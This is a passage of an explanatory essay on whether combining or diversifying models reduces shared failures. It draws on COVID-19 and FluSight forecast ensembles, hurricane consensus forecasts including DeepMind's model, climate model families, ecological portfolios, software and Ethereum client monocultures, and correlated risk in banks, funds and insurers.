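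Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI teams to avoid most of the problems that disagreement causes among people, because models have no personal friction and can explore many approaches with little effort. They may be right about friction, but bad practice spread from one of Vaid's agents to the next, as it often does in human teams. Keeping the agents apart would prevent this, but it would also prevent them from building on each other's work.

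The case for a team of models is weaker when nobody can check the answer quickly, as with an early warning of an unfamiliar disease. A health agency could still use several models to avoid relying on a bad one, but since every model failed the same 10 science questions, the models would probably all miss the same threat sometimes.

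## The record of forecasting with many models

Epidemic and hurricane forecasters have combined models many thousands of times. They publish predictions, such as next month's deaths or a storm's position in three days, that anyone can later check against what happened. Experimenters, in contrast, usually choose questions whose answers they already know. Climate scientists have compared dozens of models at length, but most of what those models predict is decades away and cannot be checked yet.

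### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst began collecting weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes contributions from more than 90 teams and 110 models by May 2022. The hub did not restrict data or methods, so the variety of models depended on who volunteered.

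Each team gave its forecast as 23 numbers. One, for example, was the number of deaths that the team thought the true figure had a 97.5 per cent chance of staying below. The Hub combined the teams' answers for each of the 23 separately. It used the average for the first seven weeks, then switched to the median in late July 2020. If five models put the 97.5 per cent level at 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 9,000 deaths, the average is 2,660 and the median is 1,100. Both methods treat all models equally. The Hub also tried more complex methods, which were slightly more accurate but less steady.

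*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. The score penalises vague forecasts and wrong ones, so lower is better. For a range that should contain the outcome half the time, the score is the width of the range plus four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A range of 40 to 60 scores 20 if the outcome is 50, and 60 if the outcome is 30. The full score combines the scores for many such ranges.

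The combined forecast's error was 39 per cent lower than that of a baseline that predicted deaths would stay at the previous week's level. Of the 26 other models compared with the same baseline, the best had an error 37 per cent lower and the median about 12 per cent lower, while nine did no better than the baseline. In the spring of 2020 nobody knew which model would turn out best, so the combination mainly protected its users against picking a bad one.

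The combination ranked in the top half of the models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, but it made the best forecast less often than any other model. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time, so outcomes fell outside them twice as often as they should have. Its ranges were still much more reliable than those of three individual models, which contained the outcome only about a third of the time.

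### When trends turned

The models and their combined forecast generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. The combined forecast's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were very wide.

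Averaging cannot remove this shared bias. Only seven of the 28 models in the evaluation explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. A median gives little weight to a minority like that, even when its forecasts are right.

The combination's worst four-week forecasts were for early December 2020, and 15 of 26 other models did better that week. But an agency that relied on whichever models had predicted earlier turning points could get many false alarms. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models only at turning points may reward those that regularly predict dramatic changes, including ones that never happen.

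The CDC's FluSight project combines forecasts of influenza hospital admissions from volunteer teams. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the combined forecast ranked second in accuracy in the first season, when only six of 23 models beat a simple baseline, and fifth in the second, when 12 of 18 did. The combined forecast was less accurate when admissions changed quickly.

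The CDC has nevertheless kept combining forecasts without taking the teams' past performance into account. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a combination in each season up to 2024–25, with about 30 teams taking part. Interest in contributing has remained high. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that 38 models had enough forecasts in 2024–25 for the CDC to evaluate them.

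### Hurricane consensus forecasts

Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult models that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, statistical models based on past storms and, since 2025, AI models. They also consult *consensus forecasts*, which combine several models' forecasts.

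The centre chooses which models to include and reviews the list before each season. A simple consensus gives every member equal weight. A corrected consensus, such as the centre's HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well and adjusts for their known biases. This requires a record of earlier storms.

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that consensus forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks did better over 2023–25 than any single model with a record covering the whole period. The best single model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had skill about 5 per cent lower than the consensus at most forecast times. Skill is the improvement over a baseline that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of similar storms. According to slides from NOAA, the best model often changes from season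 to season, so a forecaster who always followed the previous season's best model would often follow the wrong one.

The official forecasts, which people make by weighing all this guidance, matched the consensus over those three years and changed less from one forecast to the next. In 2024, the last season before the centre used AI models, the official forecasts set accuracy records at every forecast time (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*).

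### DeepMind's model

In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind did better than most of the established guidance in its first season at the centre. The table gives average errors for three-day forecasts, calculated from Cangialosi and colleagues' figures, with track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

| Forecast | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
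|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 66.5 | 45.3 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 52.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 87.4 | 57.3 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Simple consensus | 98.8 | 64.7 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| Best other single model | 100.4 | 71.0 | 16.2 | 12.0 |

DeepMind's track errors were about 30 per cent smaller than those of the simple consensus in both oceans. However, HCCA was more accurate than DeepMind on wind speed in the eastern Pacific and on Atlantic tracks five days ahead (errors of 162 nautical miles against 173), though the Atlantic comparison covers only 59 forecasts. The official forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, so their results partly reflect those predictions.

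The model did even better on tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September the model's five-day track errors in the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. On wind speed it only matched the official forecast, and HCCA did best. Most of the evidence on strong storms that year comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

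Averaging would have been a poor choice for that hurricane, Isaias. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted it in the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. An equal average of the two predictions would have put landfall on the coast in between, where neither had predicted it. Forecasters instead stayed close to DeepMind's prediction, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, cited the physics models' inconsistency and the AI models' record so far.

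Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science officer, said of an earlier success that one storm proves little (quoted by Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). DeepMind's model can also be inconsistent. Its predictions for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, varied far more than the official ones, although its average track error was lower. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner (quoted by Local 10).

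### Does one excellent model make the others unnecessary?

DeepMind's results are evidence that a combination does not always beat its best available rival. They are consistent with the mathematics, in which a model that is much better than the others can do better alone. In the Atlantic, the simple consensus's average three-day track error was 1.49 times as large as DeepMind's. Assuming that these averages are a fair stand-in for standard deviations and that neither forecast is biased, an equal average of the two forecasts would have beaten DeepMind alone only if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.27.

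But few people could have known in advance that this model was the one to trust. ECMWF's AI model was similarly good on tracks in 2025. On wind speed, it did worse than a simple forecast from past averages, according to Local 10. The centre could tell the two models apart because it accepted new models and scored them on the same storms as the old ones.

Relying on a single older model was no safer. In the Atlantic in 2025, the GFS, the leading American global model, had an average five-day track error of 362 nautical miles, more than twice HCCA's.

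The National Hurricane Center has responded by adding DeepMind's model to its simple consensus forecasts for track and wind speed, but not to HCCA, according to its *NHC Track and Intensity Models* as of June 2026. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), by DeepMind researchers and staff from the centre, reports that including the model makes a weighted consensus substantially more accurate, according to the abstract quoted in earthstuff's *WeatherNext*.

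This shows that DeepMind's model adds something to the others, but someone deciding whether to keep the others would need to know whether they add anything to DeepMind's, which it does not show. The best evidence that they do is HCCA's lead on wind speed in 2026, apparently without input from DeepMind's model.

Another reason to keep the physics models is that the AI models depend on them. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the AI models learned from reconstructions of past weather that physics models helped to produce. An error in those reconstructions could affect both kinds of model, even though they work very differently.

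Running one model many times is not a substitute for using several models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm, up from 50 the year before. The additional scenarios should capture more of the rare outcomes that the model allows for, but all 1,000 would still share any mistake in the model itself.

ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that all systems still underestimate the peak strength of some storms that intensify rapidly. A consensus forecast can be corrected for its typical error, but there are few examples of the most extreme storms to show how large the correction should be. Human forecasters detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models did in 2023–25, but their five-day wind forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 were still 8.8 knots too low on average.

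### Climate models with shared ancestors

Research centres contribute whatever climate models they have to international comparison projects, the sixth of which is CMIP6, so nobody chooses these models for their variety either. Scientists often then give each model equal weight, as the Forecast Hub did.

Many of these models are related. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) explains that one centre may contribute several versions of its model at different resolutions, and that centres share components or write them in similar ways. Centres may also reuse much of their code from one project to the next. Clouds are far smaller than the grid boxes into which a typical global model divides the atmosphere, so programmers represent them with approximate rules. Two centres that use the same rule will share its errors, even if they wrote everything else separately.

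Suppose one centre contributes four versions of a model that predicts 5 degrees of warming, and six other centres contribute one model each that predicts 3 degrees. The average is 3.8 degrees if every model has equal weight, but 3.3 if every centre does. Counting the first centre's four versions separately raises the estimate by half a degree without adding any new evidence.

Relatedness can also make a pattern look better supported than it is. Climate scientists look for *emergent constraints*, which are relationships across models between something measurable today and the warming that each model predicts. If many of the 30 models on a graph are near-copies, the graph contains much less evidence than 30 independent points would. Testing the relationship on the next generation of models helps only if those models differ enough from the previous ones. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*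 suggests that CMIP6 models offer a reasonably independent test for relationships that involve clouds, because many centres had recently rewritten their cloud code.

Researchers can estimate the effective number of independent models in a collection of climate models by comparing each model's simulation of the recent climate with observations from many places and calculating how strongly the models' errors are correlated. They can also trace which models share code and group them into families.

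Both methods have weaknesses. Models that make similar errors in today's climate may respond differently to a much warmer one, and models with different errors today may respond similarly. Shared code also matters more in some parts of a model than in others. Two models that use the same ocean component but represent clouds differently might project very different amounts of warming. Comparisons should also use the models' errors rather than their raw results, because two accurate models will produce similar results even if they share no code.

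The spread of the models' results is therefore not a reliable measure of uncertainty. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) compares the spread of CMIP6 models with the ranges that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave in its sixth assessment. The figures are for warming by the end of this century, in degrees Celsius above the late nineteenth century. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the median in brackets.

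| Emissions | CMIP6 models | IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5–3.0 (2.3) | 1.3–2.4 (1.8) |
| Intermediate | 2.3–4.1 (3.1) | 2.1–3.5 (2.7) |
| High | 3.2–5.7 (4.3) | 2.8–4.6 (3.6) |

The IPCC combined the models' projections with other evidence, including the warming that has already happened, and concluded that the models as a group projected too much warming. Someone who treated the spread of the models' high-emissions projections as the full uncertainty would have overestimated the chance of more than 5 degrees of warming and nearly ruled out anything below 3.2 degrees, which the IPCC thought possible.

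In this case the spread was too wide, but it can also be too narrow. If every model left out the carbon that thawing ground releases, the omission would add nothing to the spread, however large the carbon's effect on the climate. The CMIP6 models are those that research centres have built, and there is no reason to expect their results to cover everything that could happen.

It is too early to say whether the combined projections for the end of the century have failed. Scientists can check models against past warming, but only for one climate, whose future may include conditions that no instrument has recorded.

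### Events that happen only once

Epidemic and hurricane forecasters have shown that combining models is a good way to predict familiar quantities when nobody knows which model is best. They had the advantage of knowing what to predict. Contributors to the Forecast Hub already knew that COVID-19 was spreading, and the Hub asked them how many people would die of it in the coming weeks. Deaths are also easier to forecast than cases or hospitalisations, because they come later in the course of the disease.

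The Hub also missed much of the period when the disease was newest. Cramer and colleagues' evaluation starts in late April 2020, too late to include the first rise in deaths in many places, and the combination began only in June. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether a varied group of modellers would have noticed the threat in January.

Even for familiar events, the record contains fewer independent tests than predictions. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 556,050 predictions, but these covered only a few national waves, and an unexpected change in one wave could make thousands of them inaccurate at once. Similarly, a few long-lived storms can account for many of a season's five-day forecasts.

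The Hub's median would also have barely changed if one modeller had discovered that the disease had started spreading in a new way. The warning would have been recorded, but someone would still have had to notice it and take it seriously.

A health agency facing an unprecedented disease could use the Hub's open admission and equal weights, since neither requires a record of past performance. HCCA's weights and the Hurricane Center's confidence in DeepMind's model came from scoring models on earlier storms, and the agency would have no comparable record to use.

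## The record of failures in uniform and varied systems

Forecasters combine many models into one prediction. Farms, computers and banks mostly act separately, but variety can still help them because some may keep working when others fail. A *monoculture* is a population that relies on one model, design or supplier. If variety protects against shocks, monocultures should suffer total failures that mixed populations escape.

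### Reefs, salmon and maize

*Response diversity* is variation in how species that do the same job react to a shock. It matters more than the number of species. If ten kinds of bee all stop flying in the cold, they protect an orchard from a cold spring no better than one kind does.

On Jamaica's coral reefs, both fish and sea urchins ate the seaweed that would otherwise have smothered the coral. People caught most of the fish, but the urchins kept the reefs clear. Because the loss of fish did little visible damage, it was easy to miss that the reefs had no other grazer left. Then a disease killed nearly all the urchins in 1983. The ecologist Terence Hughes reported in 1994 that overfishing, disease and hurricanes had together reduced coral cover from more than 50 per cent to less than 5.

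The sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay, Alaska, belong to several hundred populations, each of which returns to its own stream or lake to breed. Fish in streams less than a mile apart differ genetically, according to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*. A bad year for one population may be a good year for another, so the total catch varies less than the typical population does. Ecologists call this the *portfolio effect*, after investors' habit of holding shares in many companies.

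In 2010, Daniel Schindler and colleagues used five decades of data to find that the bay's annual salmon returns were 2.2 times less variable than those of a single uniform population would have been. By the formula for the effective number of models, about five uncorrelated populations would produce the same reduction (2.2² is 4.8). Newswire.ca's *Nature Cover Study Provides New Standards for Reliable Fisheries* reports their estimate that without this diversity the fishery would close every two to three years, instead of once every 25 years.

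That estimate is a calculation, since nobody has observed Bristol Bay with a single population, but other rivers offer a rough comparison. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) found that more than 90 per cent of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin had become more synchronised over 40 years, while Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such trend. California's Central Valley Chinook, which had recently collapsed, also had a weakened portfolio effect (Carlson and Satterthwaite, 2010, *Weakened portfolio effects in California's recently collapsed Central Valley fall-run Chinook salmon*). But people have altered the Snake River far more than Bristol Bay, and the same changes could have made its salmon both scarcer and more alike.

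In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, the computer security expert Daniel Geer describes an experiment with honeybees. A honeybee queen mates with about 12 males, which gives her colony a mixture of worker families. Researchers compared such colonies with colonies whose queens had mated only once. Both kinds were equally likely to catch a disease, but the mixed colonies resisted its effects much better, and their advantage was greater for more virulent diseases.

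In 1970, about 85 per cent of the American maize crop carried the same inherited trait, called Texas cytoplasm, even though farmers could buy many hybrids from competing companies. The trait stopped plants from producing pollen, which saved seed companies the cost of removing the tassels. It also made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. The number of brands was no guide to how many fields would fail together, just as the number of AI companies is a poor guide to how many different mistakes their language models make.

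### The dispute over Microsoft

In 2003, by one estimate, more than 97 per cent of personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that a single attack could therefore disable much of the infrastructure society depends on. Backup computers protect against random faults, such as a worn-out disk, but give little protection against a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, if they have the same weakness as the computers they back up. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

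Such a cap would limit the damage from a worm, but might not stop it from spreading. If each infected computer would infect ten others when all of them were vulnerable, it would still infect five when half were immune, and the outbreak would still grow quickly. The vulnerable share would have to fall below 10 per cent for the worm to die out. In his later essay, Geer cited simulations in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40 per cent of computers were alike, which is below the limit he had proposed.

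The report was controversial. Datamation noted that the trade group that published it was often considered an adversary of Microsoft. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The main argument against diversity is that uniform systems are easier to defend. Geer accepted in his essay that an organisation whose computers are all alike may be able to manage and protect them automatically. The Slammer worm, one of his own examples, gives this some support. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, so it spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix. An organisation with several operating systems has more fixes to test and install, and may fall further behind.

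Suppose an organisation that uses one system has a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that disables all its computers. If it splits the computers equally between two systems, it has less time to protect each system, and the chance of a successful attack might rise to 5 per cent for each. If the attacks are independent, the chance of losing every computer falls to 0.25 per cent. But the average share of computers lost rises from 2 to 5 per cent, and the chance that an attacker gets in somewhere rises to almost 10 per cent. Using two systems could suit a hospital that must keep some computers running, but it would be a mistake for a firm whose secrets an attacker could steal through any one machine.

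Microsoft later found an easier way to add variety. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that attacks relying on an instruction being in a fixed place would fail on most machines. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". However, this kind of variety does not remove ordinary programming errors, which are the same in every copy.

### The CrowdStrike outage

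On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that an automatic check had failed to catch the error, and that computers crashed when they loaded the file. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected 8.5 million computers by then. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running the software were back online ten days after the faulty update.

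The CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with organisations that run critical services. A supplier with a tiny share of all computers can therefore still create a dangerous monoculture among those that run critical services. A 50 per cent limit on any one operating system's share would not have addressed this risk, because it came from a security product.

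Running different versions of CrowdStrike's main software did not protect its customers from the crashes. They could leave some computers one or two versions behind, so that those computers would keep working if a new version was faulty. But the file that caused the crashes came through a separate stream of rapid updates, which these settings did not control, and it crashed every version from 7.11 onwards.

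CrowdStrike's faulty update did not affect Macs or Linux computers, so a company with a mixture of systems would have kept some of its machines running. A company could also have been protected if its Windows computers had received the update at different times. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and staff had noticed the problem before the next stage, about 85,000 would have failed. But these updates help detect new kinds of attack, so a staged release leaves most computers without the latest protection for longer.

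### Ethereum's separate programs

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Separate teams write its programs, called clients, from a common specification, which makes Ethereum a large live example of N-version programming. Participants called validators deposit money and vote on each addition to the record. An addition becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the deposits support it. A faulty client used by validators with more than a third of the deposits can therefore prevent additions from becoming final, and one used by validators with more than two-thirds could make a false record final.

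On 4 December 2025, a fault in Prysm, a client for the Ethereum network, overloaded nearly every computer that ran it. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developers at Offchain Labs, reports that validator participation fell to 75 per cent. The network missed 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks over about four and a half hours. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms that blocks continued to become final, which requires two-thirds participation. If all validators had used Prysm, the network would probably have stopped. This is stronger evidence for diversity than a comparison of two rivers, because the clients were running on the same network during the same disturbance.

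If the fault had been in Lighthouse, another client, instead, too few validators would have been left to finalize blocks. Lighthouse may have had more than 56 per cent of the network eight days later.

In May 2023, a similar fault in Prysm did stop additions from becoming final, for about 25 minutes on one day and an hour on the next. Prysm had only a third of the network, but at least one other client had the same weakness, so participation fell to 40 per cent and then to 31 per cent. The affected clients ran out of computing power trying to process a flood of outdated votes. Lighthouse discarded the votes and kept running. Offchain Labs thinks this was the better response at the time, but that it would have caused trouble if the network had split into rival versions of the record. The clients had response diversity, but the best response depended on the shock.

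Separate teams can also make the same mistake. In February 2025, developers tried out an upgrade on Holesky, a test network. Three of the five teams that write one type of client had not set the correct address for validators' deposits, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*. If each team had an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, three or more would make it less than 1 per cent of the time. More likely, the step was easy to overlook because the address differs between networks. Most of the network used those three clients, so most of it accepted an invalid addition to the blockchain.

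The next month, on a test network called Sepolia, the fault was in the specification. *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (van der Wijden, 2025) describes how the specification required clients to report an error if the deposit system produced an unexpected type of message. Sepolia's deposit system did produce one, every client reported an error, and the network began to produce many empty blocks. Adding more clients written from the same specification would not have helped, because they would have reported the same error.

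Differences between clients can also reveal an error before it does damage. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) describes a bug report in which one client passed all three test cases and another passed only the first. With a single client, the developers would have had no second answer to compare. On a live network, however, the same disagreement could split the record in two, whereas identical clients would at least have agreed on one wrong version.

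Validators have some financial reason to avoid the most popular client. If additions stop becoming final for long enough, Ethereum fines validators that are not voting, and the fines grow as the halt continues. The failure of a small client alone does not cause a halt, so its users only miss their usual rewards. But the incentive may be weak. Few validators had changed client after the December 2025 outage, according to a comment on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*.

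### Firms that diversify in the same way

This conflict between what suits each member and what protects the whole system is sharper for banks. A bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its money over many kinds of investment, but if every bank does so, they end up with much the same investments and may all fail at once. Nicholas Beale and colleagues studied this problem in a 2011 model of banks that divide their money among risky assets.

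Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 per cent of its value and a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it, and a bank fails if it loses more than 40 per cent of its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each has an 11 per cent chance of failing, and there is a 1.2 per cent chance that both fail. If both banks divide their money equally between the assets, each bank can survive a 70 per cent fall in one asset. Each then has only a 3 per cent chance of failing, but they always fail together, so the chance that both fail more than doubles.

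In this example, separate assets are better only if losing both banks does more than 11 times as much harm as losing one. Beale and colleagues assume that harm grows faster than the number of failures, because an economy can cope with one failed bank far more easily than with many. The regulator's dilemma is whether to let each bank make itself as safe as possible or to require banks to differ. The case for requiring differences is strong only if harm grows steeply, which is hard to measure before a crisis.

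Something like this happened to investment funds in August 2007. Many funds used computer models to buy shares they expected to do well and bet against shares they expected to do badly, so that movements of the whole market would largely cancel out. Each fund typically held hundreds of positions. Yet some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5 and 30 per cent in the first part of the month, according to press reports collected in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007). On 7 and 8 August, they lost heavily while the wider stock market moved relatively little.

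Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds reduced their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. The funds whose holdings overlapped most with the original seller's lost the most. Prices partly recovered on 10 August, but funds that had already sold missed some of the recovery.

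The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the firm had seen movements of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price changes followed a bell curve, even one such day would be practically impossible, so this was a model failure. Khandani and Lo mention that people were generally unaware of how crowded these strategies had become. A fund could spread its money over hundreds of shares and still be at risk if its competitors sold the same ones.

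They called their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records and had to simulate a simple trading strategy instead. A later paper with more detailed trading data, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), also pointed to forced selling. It added another cause, which was that the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew from 8 August.

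Insurers can resemble one another because they buy their models from the same suppliers. In a survey of insurers in Bermuda, the share that used only one supplier's catastrophe model rose from 39 per cent in 2011 to 59 per cent in 2017, while the share that used all three leading suppliers fell from 21 per cent to zero. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) reports these figures and suggests that European rules contribute to the problem by requiring insurers to use certified models.

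Researchers simulated an insurance industry in which firms used one, two, three or four risk models, and ran each version 400 times. The models were equally accurate on average, but each underestimated the risk in a different region. The same catastrophes struck at the same times in every version. More than 10 per cent of firms failed at once on 4,212 occasions with one model, and on 1,561 occasions with four. The number of risks that no insurer would cover also fell by half, while the price of insurance rose by less than 1 per cent.

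The simulation assumes that the models fail in different places, which is the stronger reading of the argument's third premise. It therefore shows how much an industry could gain from such differences, but not whether real suppliers' models differ in this way. Heinrich and colleagues also distinguish averaging several models from having different insurers rely on different ones. Averaging can improve an insurer's forecasts, but if every insurer averages the same models, they will all share whatever errors remain. The industry is safer if different insurers rely on different models, and this may be true even when one supplier's model is the best.

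### What variety costs

Variety often has drawbacks in ordinary years. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010) found, in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, that among nine populations of Bristol Bay sockeye, more varied life histories went with slower growth over one or two generations and faster growth over longer periods. A manager who judged the populations over a few years could conclude that the uniform ones were better. Honeybee queens fly out to find many mates, which adds variety, but they may never return. Seed companies had adopted Texas cytoplasm because it saved them money every season, and they had to give up that saving to escape the blight.

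People also have to maintain each alternative. Every Ethereum upgrade requires several teams to write, test and later repair their own versions of the same features. If the same programmers all worked on one client, it might have fewer faults than any of the present ones. Each additional program also gives attackers something else to exploit, much as each extra guard in Sagan's argument is another possible infiltrator.

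Repairs can also take longer in a varied system. On Holesky, developers found the wrong address within an hour and quickly issued corrected software. But the network already contained conflicting versions of the record, and computers had trouble finding others that held the valid one. In *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, Seri-Levi reports that Lighthouse's stored data grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than 1,000, and that its developers had to write new recovery tools. By contrast, CrowdStrike's customers all had the same fault, so one set of instructions could help any of them.

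Paying for varied systems is easier to justify when a total failure would be very hard to reverse. A shop owner who would lose the use of the tills for a day may reasonably prefer one cheap, well-maintained system. The people who run a hospital or a national food supply have more reason to pay for an alternative, even though it will probably do slightly worse in most years.

### What case histories can show

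The record can exaggerate the advantage of variety, because the news covers a crash of 8.5 million computers but not the attacks that a well-maintained uniform system prevents. At the failure rates given earlier, about 20 of 1,000 organisations with one operating system each would lose every computer in a typical year, compared with two or three of 1,000 organisations with two. Counting only these disasters would suggest that variety made computers about eight times as safe, although the organisations with two systems would lose more than twice as many computers overall.

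The bias can also work the other way, because there may be nothing to report when a varied system survives a shock. The failure of Prysm is well documented because its developers publish their mistakes. Many companies may have avoided a shutdown because they happened to use two suppliers, without anyone recording it as a success for variety.

Uniform and varied systems also tend to differ in other respects. Geer and colleagues blamed Windows' security problems on its complexity as well as its dominance, and estimated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. If so, a less popular system might have been safer even if everyone had adopted it. But attackers have more to gain from a flaw in a popular system, so a rival's good record may partly reflect its small market share.

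The honeybee experiment, the insurance simulation and the Prysm outage are more informative because they compare different designs under the same kind of shock. They make it reasonable to believe that variety can prevent total failure when a shock affects only some designs, but they can't show how often shocks are limited in this way. The Sepolia fault, for example, affected every client. Estimating how common shared failures are would require counting many incidents, including minor ones.
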